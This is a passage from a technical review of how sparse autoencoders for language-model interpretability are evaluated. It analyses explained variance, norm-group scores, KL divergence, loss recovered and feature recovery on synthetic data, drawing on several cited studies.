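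If the mean came from the ordinary tokens alone, the Qwen SAEs would probably score close to 72% on them. Anyone who removes tokens should therefore recompute the mean on the remaining tokens. In the Qwen Scope test, the researchers applied the same cut-off to their calibration sample, which avoids the problem.

### Why scores by norm group are hard to compare

A researcher can group the tokens by norm and calculate a score for each group instead of discarding outliers. The scores depend heavily on the denominator. Suppose 90% of tokens have a variance of 1 around their own mean and an average squared error of 0.3. The other 10% have a variance of 4 around their own mean and an average squared error of 3, and the two means are 100 units apart.

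| Tokens | Distances from the group's own mean | Distances from the overall mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 70% | 99.7% |
| Outliers | 25% | 99.96% |
| All tokens | – | 99.94% |

The errors are the same in both columns. The distance between the groups is part of the overall variance but not of the variance within either group. If group g has a share p_g of the tokens and a mean μ_g, then

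V = Σ p_g (V_g + ‖μ_g − μ‖²)

where V_g is the variance around the group's own mean. This is why the score for all tokens can be higher than the score for every group. With group means, the score measures how well the SAE distinguishes tokens within a group. With the overall mean, an SAE gets most of the credit for recognising which group a token belongs to.

Scores for two groups of tokens are hard to compare because both the error and the variance it is divided by change. Two SAEs can be compared directly on the same group, since the variance is the same for both and the ratio of their FVUs is the ratio of their errors. If papers reported each group's error, variance, mean and share of tokens, readers could calculate every version of the score.

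### The cosine-scored SAE study

Naihin and Stambler (2026) report the most extreme published scores by norm group in *Size Doesn't Matter*. They argue that the usual encoder depends too much on the size of an activation. It scores latents by dot products, so making an activation 100 times longer makes every latent's score 100 times larger. But the language model rescales activations before each attention or MLP block, which discards most of the information about their length.

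Their encoder replaces the dot product with

‖x‖ᵃ · cos(x, w)

where x is the activation after subtracting the decoder bias and w is the latent's encoder direction. (A learned scale and bias complete the formula.) With a = 1 this is a dot product for a w of length 1, and with a = 0 the length of x has no effect. The SAE learns a during training, either as one exponent for all latents or as a separate exponent for each. The shared exponent settled at 0.26, so an activation 100 times longer makes this term only about 3.3 times larger.

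Naihin and Stambler trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B and divided tokens into four equal groups by norm. Single-latent probing is the accuracy of classifiers that each use only one latent, averaged over eight datasets:

| Measure | Standard | Cosine, shared exponent | Cosine, separate exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance, overall | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.771 |
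| Lowest quarter by norm | 0.738 | 0.732 | 0.733 |
| Second quarter | 0.763 | 0.760 | 0.762 |
| Third quarter | 0.778 | 0.777 | 0.778 |
| Top quarter | −183.5 | 0.329 | 0.252 |
| Single-latent probing | 0.667 | 0.808 | 0.813 |

In the top quarter of tokens, the standard SAE's squared error was about 275 times that of the SAE with a shared exponent. This comparison is valid because the denominator is the same. It is puzzling that the two SAEs have the same overall score despite such a large difference.

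Naihin and Stambler attribute this to the denominator. They divide each quarter's error by the variance within that quarter, which they say is small compared with the overall variance, so the error in the top quarter adds little to the overall score. With an overall FVU of 0.23, this explanation can hold only if the variance within the top quarter is at most 0.5% of the overall variance.

Another of their measurements rules this out if both scores use the same tokens. They report that the standard SAE's reconstructions in the top quarter of tokens by norm had 9.5 times the norm of the input. The distance between such a reconstruction and its input x is at least 8.5 times the norm of x, so the squared error is at least 72 times the squared norm of x. The top quarter holds at least a quarter of the total squared norm, and the total squared norm is at least as large as the total variance. The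 overall FVU would therefore be at least 72/4 = 18, and the pooled score would be at most −17.

The factor of 9.5 may instead come from an average that a few extreme tokens dominate. Even then, with an overall FVU of 0.23, the squared norms of tokens with this much overshoot could total at most 0.3% of the variance. Delisle and Tan found that extreme tokens accounted for about 99% of the variance at the same layer of the same model.

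Averaging over tokens does not easily resolve the conflict either. Naihin and Stambler describe their explained variance as "computed per token and aggregated", which could mean that each token counts equally. An outlier reconstructed at 9.5 times its true norm would then have a ratio of about 72, so one such token in a thousand would lower the standard SAE's score by about 0.07, yet the three overall scores differ by only 0.002.

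The most likely explanation is that the overall scores leave out extreme tokens and the scores by quarter include them. The two sets of scores come from different experiments, and the paper does not say which tokens each one used. The paper also seems to give two different explained variances for the same SAEs. In one experiment, two SAEs trained on 50 million tokens, with probing scores of 0.530 and 0.648, have explained variances of 0.723 and 0.726. In another, SAEs with identical probing scores have explained variances of at least 0.97. Including outliers that the SAEs reconstruct well could produce a gap this large.

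If this is right, the overall tie reflects only ordinary tokens. The top-quarter score may also reflect only a small part of that quarter. Delisle and Tan found that extreme tokens made up 0.8% of all tokens at this layer, which would be about 3% of the top quarter. The standard SAE could reconstruct the other 97% as well as it reconstructs the third quarter and still score −184 on the top quarter. Scoring tokens above a median-based cut-off separately would show whether it does.

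The cause of the overshoot is uncertain, but the fixed threshold that BatchTopK SAEs use outside training may contribute. If a token's activation is 100 times longer than usual, far more latents exceed a threshold suited to ordinary tokens, and their overlapping directions can add up to a reconstruction that is much too long. In one comparison, the standard SAE used 328 latents per token, compared with 122 for the SAE with separate exponents.

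The difference in probing accuracy is also hard to measure precisely. For the standard SAE trained on 50 million tokens, the paper reports accuracies of 0.530, 0.694 and 0.731 in three experiments with nominally identical settings. The cosine version scored 7–12 points higher each time, so the direction of the difference looks reliable despite the variation between experiments. The advantage was only 3.4 points on Gemma 2 2B, and it disappeared at deep layers of the Pythia and Falcon models, which use a different kind of normalisation.

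Naihin and Stambler trace most of the gap to latents that respond to large norms. Of the standard SAE's 64,450 live latents, 55,789 had no match in the cosine SAE, and 86% of their activations fell in the top quarter by norm. When they restricted both SAEs to matched latents, the gap in probing accuracy shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0. In another test, they kept a standard SAE's weights but applied the cosine formula when reading activations. Explained variance fell from 0.709 to 0.599, while probing accuracy rose from 0.694 to 0.763.

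## Whether the unexplained part matters to the model

Explained variance weights squared error equally in every direction. A language model's predictions are more sensitive to errors in some directions than in others, so an SAE that leaves 10% of the variance unexplained can distort those predictions less than one that leaves 1% unexplained.

### Variance and sensitivity

Let e = x − x̂ be the error on one token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities with the reconstruction are from its original ones. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. An error of zero therefore gives the lowest possible divergence, where the slope is also zero, and the first term that remains for a small error is quadratic:

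KL ≈ ½ eᵀHe

The matrix H describes the curvature, or how quickly the divergence grows in each direction. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025) derives the same expansion for errors in the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities p. The curvature with respect to the logits is diag(p) − ppᵀ, the Fisher information. If a matrix J describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation, then H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

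The change in the model's cross-entropy loss on the actual next token also has a first-order term, −gᵀe, where g is the gradient of the loss. This term averages to zero if the model's probabilities match the true frequencies of the next token. The average increase in loss is then also ½ eᵀHe.

Explained variance uses ‖e‖², which is eᵀHe with H replaced by the identity matrix. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one direction and 1 along another, and the curvatures are 0.01 and 0.4. SAE A makes an average squared error of 10 along the first direction only. SAE B reconstructs the first direction perfectly but always returns the mean along the second:

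| | Squared error | Explained variance | ½ eᵀHe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 10 | 90.1% | 0.05 |
| SAE B | 1 | 99.0% | 0.20 |

SAE B has a tenth of the error but does four times the damage.

The two measures agree if SAEs' errors differ in total size but are spread over directions in the same proportions. This seems roughly true within one family of SAEs. When Gao and colleagues varied the number of latents at a fixed L0, both the KL divergence and the increase in loss followed a power law in the MSE. But at the same MSE, their TopK SAEs damaged GPT-2 Small's predictions less than other designs, so explained variance is a less reliable guide to this damage when the designs differ.

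Comparing explained variance between language models is even riskier. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, describes TopK SAEs with 8 active latents on the middle layers of two Pythia models. Explained variance was 0.81 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.96 for the 410-million-parameter model, but inserting the reconstructions raised the models' losses by 66% and 77%, respectively. The variance per token was 18 times larger in the bigger model. The log's figures also imply that the first principal component held 85–92% of that variance, which probably explains much of the bigger model's high score.

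The difference in damage is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap and each SAE was trained on only 10 million tokens. With 32 active latents and 100 million training tokens, the increases were 10% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger one, which reverses the order.

### Gurnee's test against random errors

In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 Small with SAE reconstructions, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. The reconstructions changed the next-token predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much, measured by KL divergence. The gap appeared at every layer. It remained when Gurnee replaced the activation at only one token in each text, and after a correction for reconstructed vectors that were too short.

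Under the quadratic formula, a random error of length ‖e‖ has an average effect of ½‖e‖² times the average curvature over all d directions. If the errors are small enough for the formula to hold, a ratio of 3 means that SAE errors lie along directions three times as sensitive as the average direction. This ratio would be unsurprising if the model makes little use of directions along which real activations hardly vary, because much of a random vector's length lies in those directions and probably little of an SAE error's does.

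Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the test and confirmed the gap, then tried a more realistic baseline. They drew two random vectors from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and used their difference as the direction of the error. These errors changed the predictions about as much as SAE errors did, especially at layer 6, although the comparison varied considerably between layers. Using the difference between two real activations as the direction gave similar results.

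The choice of direction matters because some directions partly delete the original activation, which has a larger effect. An earlier baseline did this by moving each activation towards another random one, a direction that includes the negative of the original.

SAE errors therefore no longer look unusually harmful. But if an SAE had learned which directions matter to the model, its errors should do less harm than random errors with the same covariance, because it would leave errors where they do little harm. The SAEs in this test showed little sign of this.

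Lee and Heimersheim also show that the quadratic formula holds only over a limited range. As they increased the length of an error, the KL divergence typically stayed low at first and then rose roughly linearly. The curvature measured at the original activation may therefore be a poor predictor of the effect of a large SAE error.

### What the error consists of

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) found that much of an SAE's error can be predicted from the activation, so it is not pure noise. They studied published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using only tokens after position 200 in each text. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map from activations to error vectors on 150,000 tokens and tested it on another 97,000.

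The map explained about half of the variance in the error vectors, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with linear fits explaining 70–95% of its variation, which the abstract summarises as over 90%.

Larger SAEs also made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's errors well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant. A wider dictionary therefore lowers the error, but mostly the same contexts remain difficult.

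When an SAE is missing a feature, a linear map can predict the resulting error from the activation. Suppose activations have three coordinates, each representing one feature, and the SAE has no latent for the third. For the activation (3, 4, 2), it returns (3, 4, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 2). The linear map that keeps only the third coordinate predicts the error exactly on every token. If the SAE had a latent for the third feature but activated it only above a threshold, the error would depend on whether the feature crossed the threshold, and no linear map could predict it perfectly.

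Engels and colleagues use this idea to divide the unexplained variance into three parts:

- **Absent features** are the part that should disappear as the dictionary grows.
- **Linear error** is the part that a linear map can predict but that should remain even in a very wide SAE.
- **Nonlinear error** is what remains after the linear map's prediction has been added to the reconstruction.

Suppose an SAE has an FVU of 0.30 and a linear map predicts half of its error. The nonlinear part is then 0.15. If a curve fitted to SAEs of increasing width levels off at an FVU of 0.20, absent features account for 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, and the linear error that remains however wide the SAE is comes to 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05.

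The nonlinear part can be measured on one SAE, but separating the other two parts requires extrapolating the curve beyond the widest SAE available. Engels and colleagues also assume that nonlinear error stays constant as SAEs get wider at a fixed L0. The error was approximately constant at the middle layers they tested but fell somewhat at other layers.

Two experiments suggest that the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. New SAEs trained on the linear part left 54% of its variance unexplained, while those trained on the nonlinear part left 59%. The latents learned from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points easier to interpret. A better method of choosing latent values for the existing dictionary lowered the total FVU by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Nonlinear error therefore probably contains fewer features that a larger SAE could learn than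 linear error does.

The unexplained part of the activations still affects the model's performance. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstructions and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. The nonlinear part is therefore not harmless noise, and for this particular split, the share of unexplained variance is a fair guide to the performance lost.

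### Replacing several layers at once

The damage from an error also depends on what later layers do with it. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026), the language model's loss was 15.7 bits per token with an SAE inserted at early layers and 6.2 at late ones, compared with 5.3 for the original model. Guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would give 15.6. Early SAEs may simply reconstruct worse, or the many layers after them may amplify a small error. To separate these explanations, the paper measures the divergence immediately after the SAE or one layer later, then tracks its growth over more layers.

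Errors can also build up when several SAEs operate in the same model. Later activations contain much of what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so separately trained SAEs encode much of the same information repeatedly. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, introduced residualised SAEs to avoid this. They fit a linear map with a constant term from one selected layer to the next, and train the later SAE only on what the map does not predict. The reconstruction at the later layer is

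x̂₂ = Ax̂₁ + c + r̂₂

where A and c define the map, x̂₁ is the reconstruction at the earlier layer and r̂₂ is the later SAE's output.

Residualised SAEs explained less of the variance in the full activations than ordinary SAEs did, but they usually preserved the model's predictions better. On four layers of Pythia-1.4B, explained variance rose from 0.78 to 0.86 for residualised SAEs as k increased from 40 to 320, and from 0.82 to 0.90 for ordinary ones. When Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers of Gemma 2 9B one after another in a single run, the loss increased by 0.74–1.09 with residualised SAEs and by 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones. In the same test on Pythia, ordinary SAEs increased the loss less at very low k, but residualised SAEs were better at k = 160 and k = 320.

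Poduval and colleagues suggest that their SAEs devote less capacity to information that the model merely carries forward, and more to what the next layers use. Another possible reason is that, in their formula, the reconstruction at the fourth layer uses latents from all four SAEs, so it can have up to four times as many active latents as an ordinary SAE with the same k. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of choosing better directions.

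This matters most in a second test, which gave every SAE the original model's activations as input. Residualised SAEs did better at every sparsity level on Pythia, with a loss of 2.398 at k = 320 compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. But replacing the whole residual stream at the last selected layer overwrites the effects of all earlier replacements, so the loss depends only on the last reconstruction, which draws on the most latents. The one-after-another test is better evidence about combining SAEs, because each SAE's input includes the errors of those before it.

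### Training on the model's predictions

An SAE can be trained directly to preserve the model's predictions. In 2024 Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to minimize the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and those it makes when the SAE's reconstructions replace its activations. This takes a lot of compute because every training step has to run the language model and send gradients back through it.

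In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) trained SAEs on MSE alone, then added the KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens, rescaling it at every step so that the two terms had equal weight. This removed 20–50% of the increase in loss caused by inserting the reconstructions. On Gemma 2 2B, the results matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels. The sparsest SAE, with k = 20, did worse than full end-to-end training, but it was still improving when training ended.

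Much of the damage was easy to correct. A rank-2 adjustment to the SAE's weight matrices, which can change each matrix's output along only two directions, achieved more than half of the improvement. Other small corrections achieved about 60% of it, but combining them with the final training stage added little. We would expect this if a few sensitive directions caused much of the damage, although the experiments did not measure the curvature.

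An SAE can also do the opposite and ignore directions that have little effect on the predictions. When Karvonen used only the KL divergence in the final stage, the language model's loss was almost the same as with both the KL and MSE terms, but the MSE was much worse. Explained variance would therefore fall even though the predictions were about as good. The MSE term is still useful because many different activations can lead to the same prediction, and without it the reconstruction may change how the model computes that prediction.

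*Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) also includes two baseline SAEs trained only on the model's output. Both replace the activations in the middle part of a text, but one learns from the model's predictions in that part and the other from its predictions in the text that follows. The second objective rewards an SAE for preserving information that the model uses only later.

An SAE that better preserves the model's predictions does not necessarily have more influential latents. Lee and Heimersheim moved GPT-2's activations along the decoder directions of end-to-end and ordinary SAEs, and found that the end-to-end directions did not affect the model's predictions more than the ordinary ones did. Karvonen found that end-to-end SAEs had similar losses to other SAEs but did worse on several SAEBench tests of their latents.

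### The limits of loss recovered

Loss recovered measures the effect on predictions, but even weak SAEs score well because the metric compares them with deleting the activation. If deletion raises the loss from 3 to 12, an SAE that raises it to 3.9 recovers 90%. Yet the geometric mean of the probability the model gives the correct token falls to 41% of its original value.

A less destructive baseline spreads out the scores. *SharedSAE* (2026) replaces the activations with their mean instead of zero, so an SAE gets no credit for reproducing a constant vector. If the mean raised the loss to 6 in the example, the same SAE would recover 70%. An SAE that raised the loss to 3.2 would recover 93%, compared with 98% with the zero baseline. The baseline still differs between layers and models, so papers should also report the increase in loss.

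The loss also depends only on the probability of the correct token, and changing the baseline does not fix this. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction changes them to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss is unchanged and the SAE recovers 100%, but the KL divergence is 0.42 because the other two tokens have swapped probabilities.

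Loss recovered can exceed 100%. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, they chose the layer whose activation contributed most to predicting the next token, according to the gradient. With 64 active latents, the SAE's reconstructions lowered the model's loss by 0.20, for a loss recovered of 103%. An ordinary TopK SAE on layer 11 raised the loss by 0.10.

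Using the correct answer to choose the layer could have leaked information about that answer. But the loss fell by a similar amount, 0.206, when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own most likely token instead.

By other measures, the reconstructions were less faithful than those of the TopK SAE. Their normalised error was 0.24 against 0.13, and their KL divergence was 495 against 109. The KL values are probably this large because the paper sums them over many tokens. Zeng and colleagues argue that the SAE removes parts of the activation that interfere with prediction. To test this, they split the error into a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it, and added each back to the reconstruction. The perpendicular part raised the loss by 0.33, while the part along the gradient lowered it by 0.11.

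A first-order estimate at the original activation would assign no effect to the perpendicular part, so the result is another sign that gradients alone are not enough to identify which errors matter. It also supports the claim that removing this part improved the predictions. But a researcher who wants to explain the original model needs to preserve its mistakes and uncertainty too, because an SAE that removes them describes a somewhat different model.

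In a final experiment, Zeng and colleagues kept the encoder fixed and trained the decoder to match the original model's predictions as well as its activations. The KL divergence fell from 495 to 98, but loss recovered also fell, from 1.03 to 0.99. Someone choosing between the two SAEs by loss recovered would therefore reject the one that reproduces the model's predictions far more closely.

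## Whether a high score means the right features

An SAE can explain nearly all the variance in a set of activations with latents that match few of the underlying features. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) and always appear together with equal strength. A single latent along (0.71, 0.71) then reconstructs every activation perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that no reconstruction objective can reliably separate such a pair without further assumptions. Reconstruction can also favour the wrong latents even when the features often appear apart and an SAE should be able to distinguish them.

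### How researchers measure recovery

Nobody knows the true features in a real language model, so researchers use synthetic data to test whether an SAE recovers the right ones. They choose the feature directions, pick at random which features are active and how strongly, and add up the scaled directions to make activations for training the SAE.

Matched cosine similarity compares the directions of latents and features. It pairs each latent with a different feature to maximize the total cosine similarity, ignoring signs, and then averages over the pairs. A perfect match scores 1, but a random dictionary still scores above 0, because among many directions some will partly align with any given feature by chance. With 16,384 random features in 768 dimensions, a typical feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour. Some studies instead take the nearest latent for each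 feature, so one latent can count for several features.

F1 measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. Suppose a feature is present on 100 tokens, and its latent is active on 90 of those and 30 others. The latent's precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is 0.82 here.

### Too few active latents reward mixed features

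In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a toy model with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions. On average, 11 features were active at a time, and some tended to occur together or apart. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 18, some latents mixed several features, but many were still correct. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features.

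They then constructed an SAE with the true features as its latents, also limited to an L0 of 5. Its MSE was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE with the mixed latents. Both SAEs were tested on the same activations, so the correct one left 79% more variance unexplained. The comparison is slightly unfair to the correct SAE, because it had no bias and could not add the average contribution of the features it left out. A bias would probably close about a third of the gap if the features have a typical strength of about 1, and the rest of the gap comes from mixing.

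A smaller example shows why mixing pays. Feature A has the direction (1, 0) and feature B has (0, 1), both with strength 1. A appears alone on 40% of tokens, both appear on another 40%, and neither appears on the rest. The SAE has two latents and no biases, and it can activate only one latent per token:

| Latent directions | Error when A is alone | Error when both are present | Average error | Explained variance |
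|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| (0.83, 0.55) and (0, 1) | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The correct latents do no better than always predicting the mean. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use the second row to show that tilting the latent for A towards B reduces the average error. The SAE in the last row replaces the latent for B with one for "both", which removes the error completely.

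Their theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a latent for A is active while B is present but has no active latent. Tilting A's latent towards B by a small amount ε recovers some of B, which lowers the error by an amount proportional to ε. On tokens where A appears without B, the tilt raises the error by an amount proportional to ε², which is much smaller. With ε = 0.1 in the example, the error falls from 1 to 0.80 when both features are present and rises from 0 to 0.01 when A is alone. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error, so gradient descent moves away from the correct dictionary even if training starts there.

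The theorem assumes an SAE without biases, and it predicts mixing even between independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a slightly different result when they trained SAEs on a model with five features, an average of two of them active at a time. They started an SAE from the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Four of the latents picked up a positive component of the fifth feature if it was positively correlated with their own features, a negative component if it was negatively correlated, and none if it was uncorrelated. The decoder bias probably explains the difference, because it can supply the average of the missing contribution, so mixing improves reconstruction only when features are correlated.

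Negative components are a particular problem for interpretation because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that could contain a negative amount of Harry Potter.

### Choosing L0

Researchers often choose L0 from the sparsity–reconstruction curve. *AudioSAE* (2026) tried values of k from 25 to 200 on speech and audio models and chose 50 as the best compromise. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) chose the trained SAE with the best trade-off, judged partly by how sparse people would expect the code to be. Other researchers set a minimum score. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) required at least 0.85 for most SAEs in its main experiments.

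If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, these methods can choose an L0 at which no latent is correct. In their toy model, SAEs trained with an L0 below the true value had lower reconstruction error than the correct SAE, so a curve of error against L0 would make the correct SAE look like a worse design.

They propose a different guide, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. If two latents each include 0.3 of the same third feature, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Widespread mixing should therefore raise the average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the true L0.

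They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that use a few latents, tested on more than 100 tasks, were most accurate at an L0 near 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100. The four SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B in the earlier description-length comparison were also below 100, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 for that layer is 200–250.

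That estimate is for a particular dictionary size. In the toy model, an SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features did best near an L0 of 7.6, because it had fewer features to represent. A single L0 may also suit some latents better than others. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma, some latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed. *SoftSAE* (2026) argues that complex inputs need more latents than simple ones, so it trains the SAE to set k for each input instead of using a fixed k.

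The similarity test has limits too. On layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, the average was nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so the test is better at ruling out values that are too low than at finding the best one. It also requires training several SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, which worked in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models.

A low similarity does not show that the latents are right, either. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine similarity of about 0.017, so an SAE with a random decoder would also score low. And if related features in a real model have similar directions, the correct dictionary will not have the lowest possible average similarity.

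Whether L0 falls or rises during training also affects which features an SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained two SAEs that both finished at the correct L0 of 11. The one that started at 20 learned the right features, but the one that started at 2 kept many wrong ones. It is therefore safer to start with a large k and reduce it than to start with a small k and increase it.

### Explained variance of 71% with most features missing

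Setting L0 correctly is not always enough to recover the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features active at a time. They gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and a target L0 of 20.

When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that its strict limit on the number of active latents per token allows fewer alternative solutions.

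In a second dataset, the most common features were about 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. Each of the four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

The low percentages partly reflect how uneven the feature frequencies were. In the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of the variance, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The three weaker designs may therefore have represented much of what was active on a typical token. But someone looking for a rare feature, such as one for an unusual kind of deception, would probably not find it, and could not tell from the explained variance that it was missing.

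The task was also very hard for an SAE's encoder. A feature that is present has a dot product of about 1 with the activation, while the dot products of absent features vary by about 0.5 because 20 other directions overlap with them. Roughly 50 of the 3,180 absent features will therefore have a larger dot product than a typical present one. Even an encoder that used the true directions would often activate the wrong latents.

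*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) found a more extreme mismatch with L1-penalised ReLU SAEs. The data had 256 features in 64 dimensions, with four to eight active on average. The reported errors imply that the SAEs explained more than 99.8% of the variance in every setting, but at most 3.6% of the features had their own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. Doubling the training time in one setting made almost no difference.

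Checking L0 would have revealed this failure. The SAEs activated 75 to 123 latents per token, more than the 64 numbers they were reconstructing, so they could reconstruct those numbers almost perfectly without learning the features. The SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are more troubling because they had the right target L0 and a plausible score.

### Partly random SAEs on a real model

Korznikov and colleagues could not check which features an SAE learned from real activations, so they tested how well an SAE performs when it is kept from learning features. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and kept some of each SAE's parameters at or near their random starting values. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions, and a frozen encoder keeps its random weights. A soft-frozen decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with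 its starting direction.

The results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Single-latent probing | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the probing test, so the frozen decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing. The soft-frozen SAE's latents were also nearly as easy to describe automatically, scoring 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that standard tests cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept by chance.

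Explained variance separated the trained and partly random SAEs better than the other tests. The trained SAEs scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons across two models, but on probing in only 21 and on causal editing in only 20. Even the soft-frozen SAE left 45% more variance unexplained than the trained one. The gap can be much larger with smaller dictionaries, as with the frozen decoder in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*.

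The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting direction has practically no chance of having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature. But a latent can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach about 0.6 with almost any feature, because almost all features are nearly at right angles to that start. Two random directions in this space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The good results of the soft-frozen SAE may therefore come largely from what its decoder learns.

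The fully frozen SAEs are better evidence that the tests are weak. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In many settings, SAEs trained on random versions of Pythia had reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the real models. A random transformer's activations still have structure because they carry information about the input token. The scores don't show whether the model learned that structure.

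### SynthSAEBench

The synthetic tests described so far leave out much of what might make real features hard to separate. For SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with correlations between features and a wide range of frequencies. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only when a general one such as "dog" does. On average, 34 features are active at a time. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

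Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, by both matched cosine similarity and F1, even though their explained variance was relatively poor. Their best F1 was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the activations with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the activations contained information that the SAEs didn't extract. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision.

Matching Pursuit SAEs had the opposite result: they had the highest explained variance but recovered features poorly. They choose latents one at a time, taking the one whose direction best fits what is still unexplained and subtracting its contribution before choosing the next.

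Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the overlap between features by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. Fewer dimensions mean more overlap. As overlap increased, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance, while their matched cosine similarity and F1 fell. The other designs explained less variance, as one would expect from a harder problem.

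Activations with fewer dimensions are easier to fit with chosen directions, even if the directions are meaningless. If an SAE could pick the closest 25 of 4,096 random directions for a random activation, they would explain about 45% of its squared length in 256 dimensions but only 12% in 1,536. An ordinary encoder benefits less from such chance matches because it computes all its latents in one pass and cannot choose some to fit the error left by others.

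Stronger correlations had a similar but weaker effect. They raised explained variance for every design except Matryoshka and slightly lowered F1, which fits the mixing described in *Sparse but Wrong*.

The ranking of designs is less certain than these results suggest. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and found Matryoshka the worst at recovery. They matched each feature to its nearest latent instead of matching one to one, and reused the settings from their own experiment. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had changed the training of Matryoshka SAEs to revive dead latents, which were common at low L0, so the difference may come from training rather than design.

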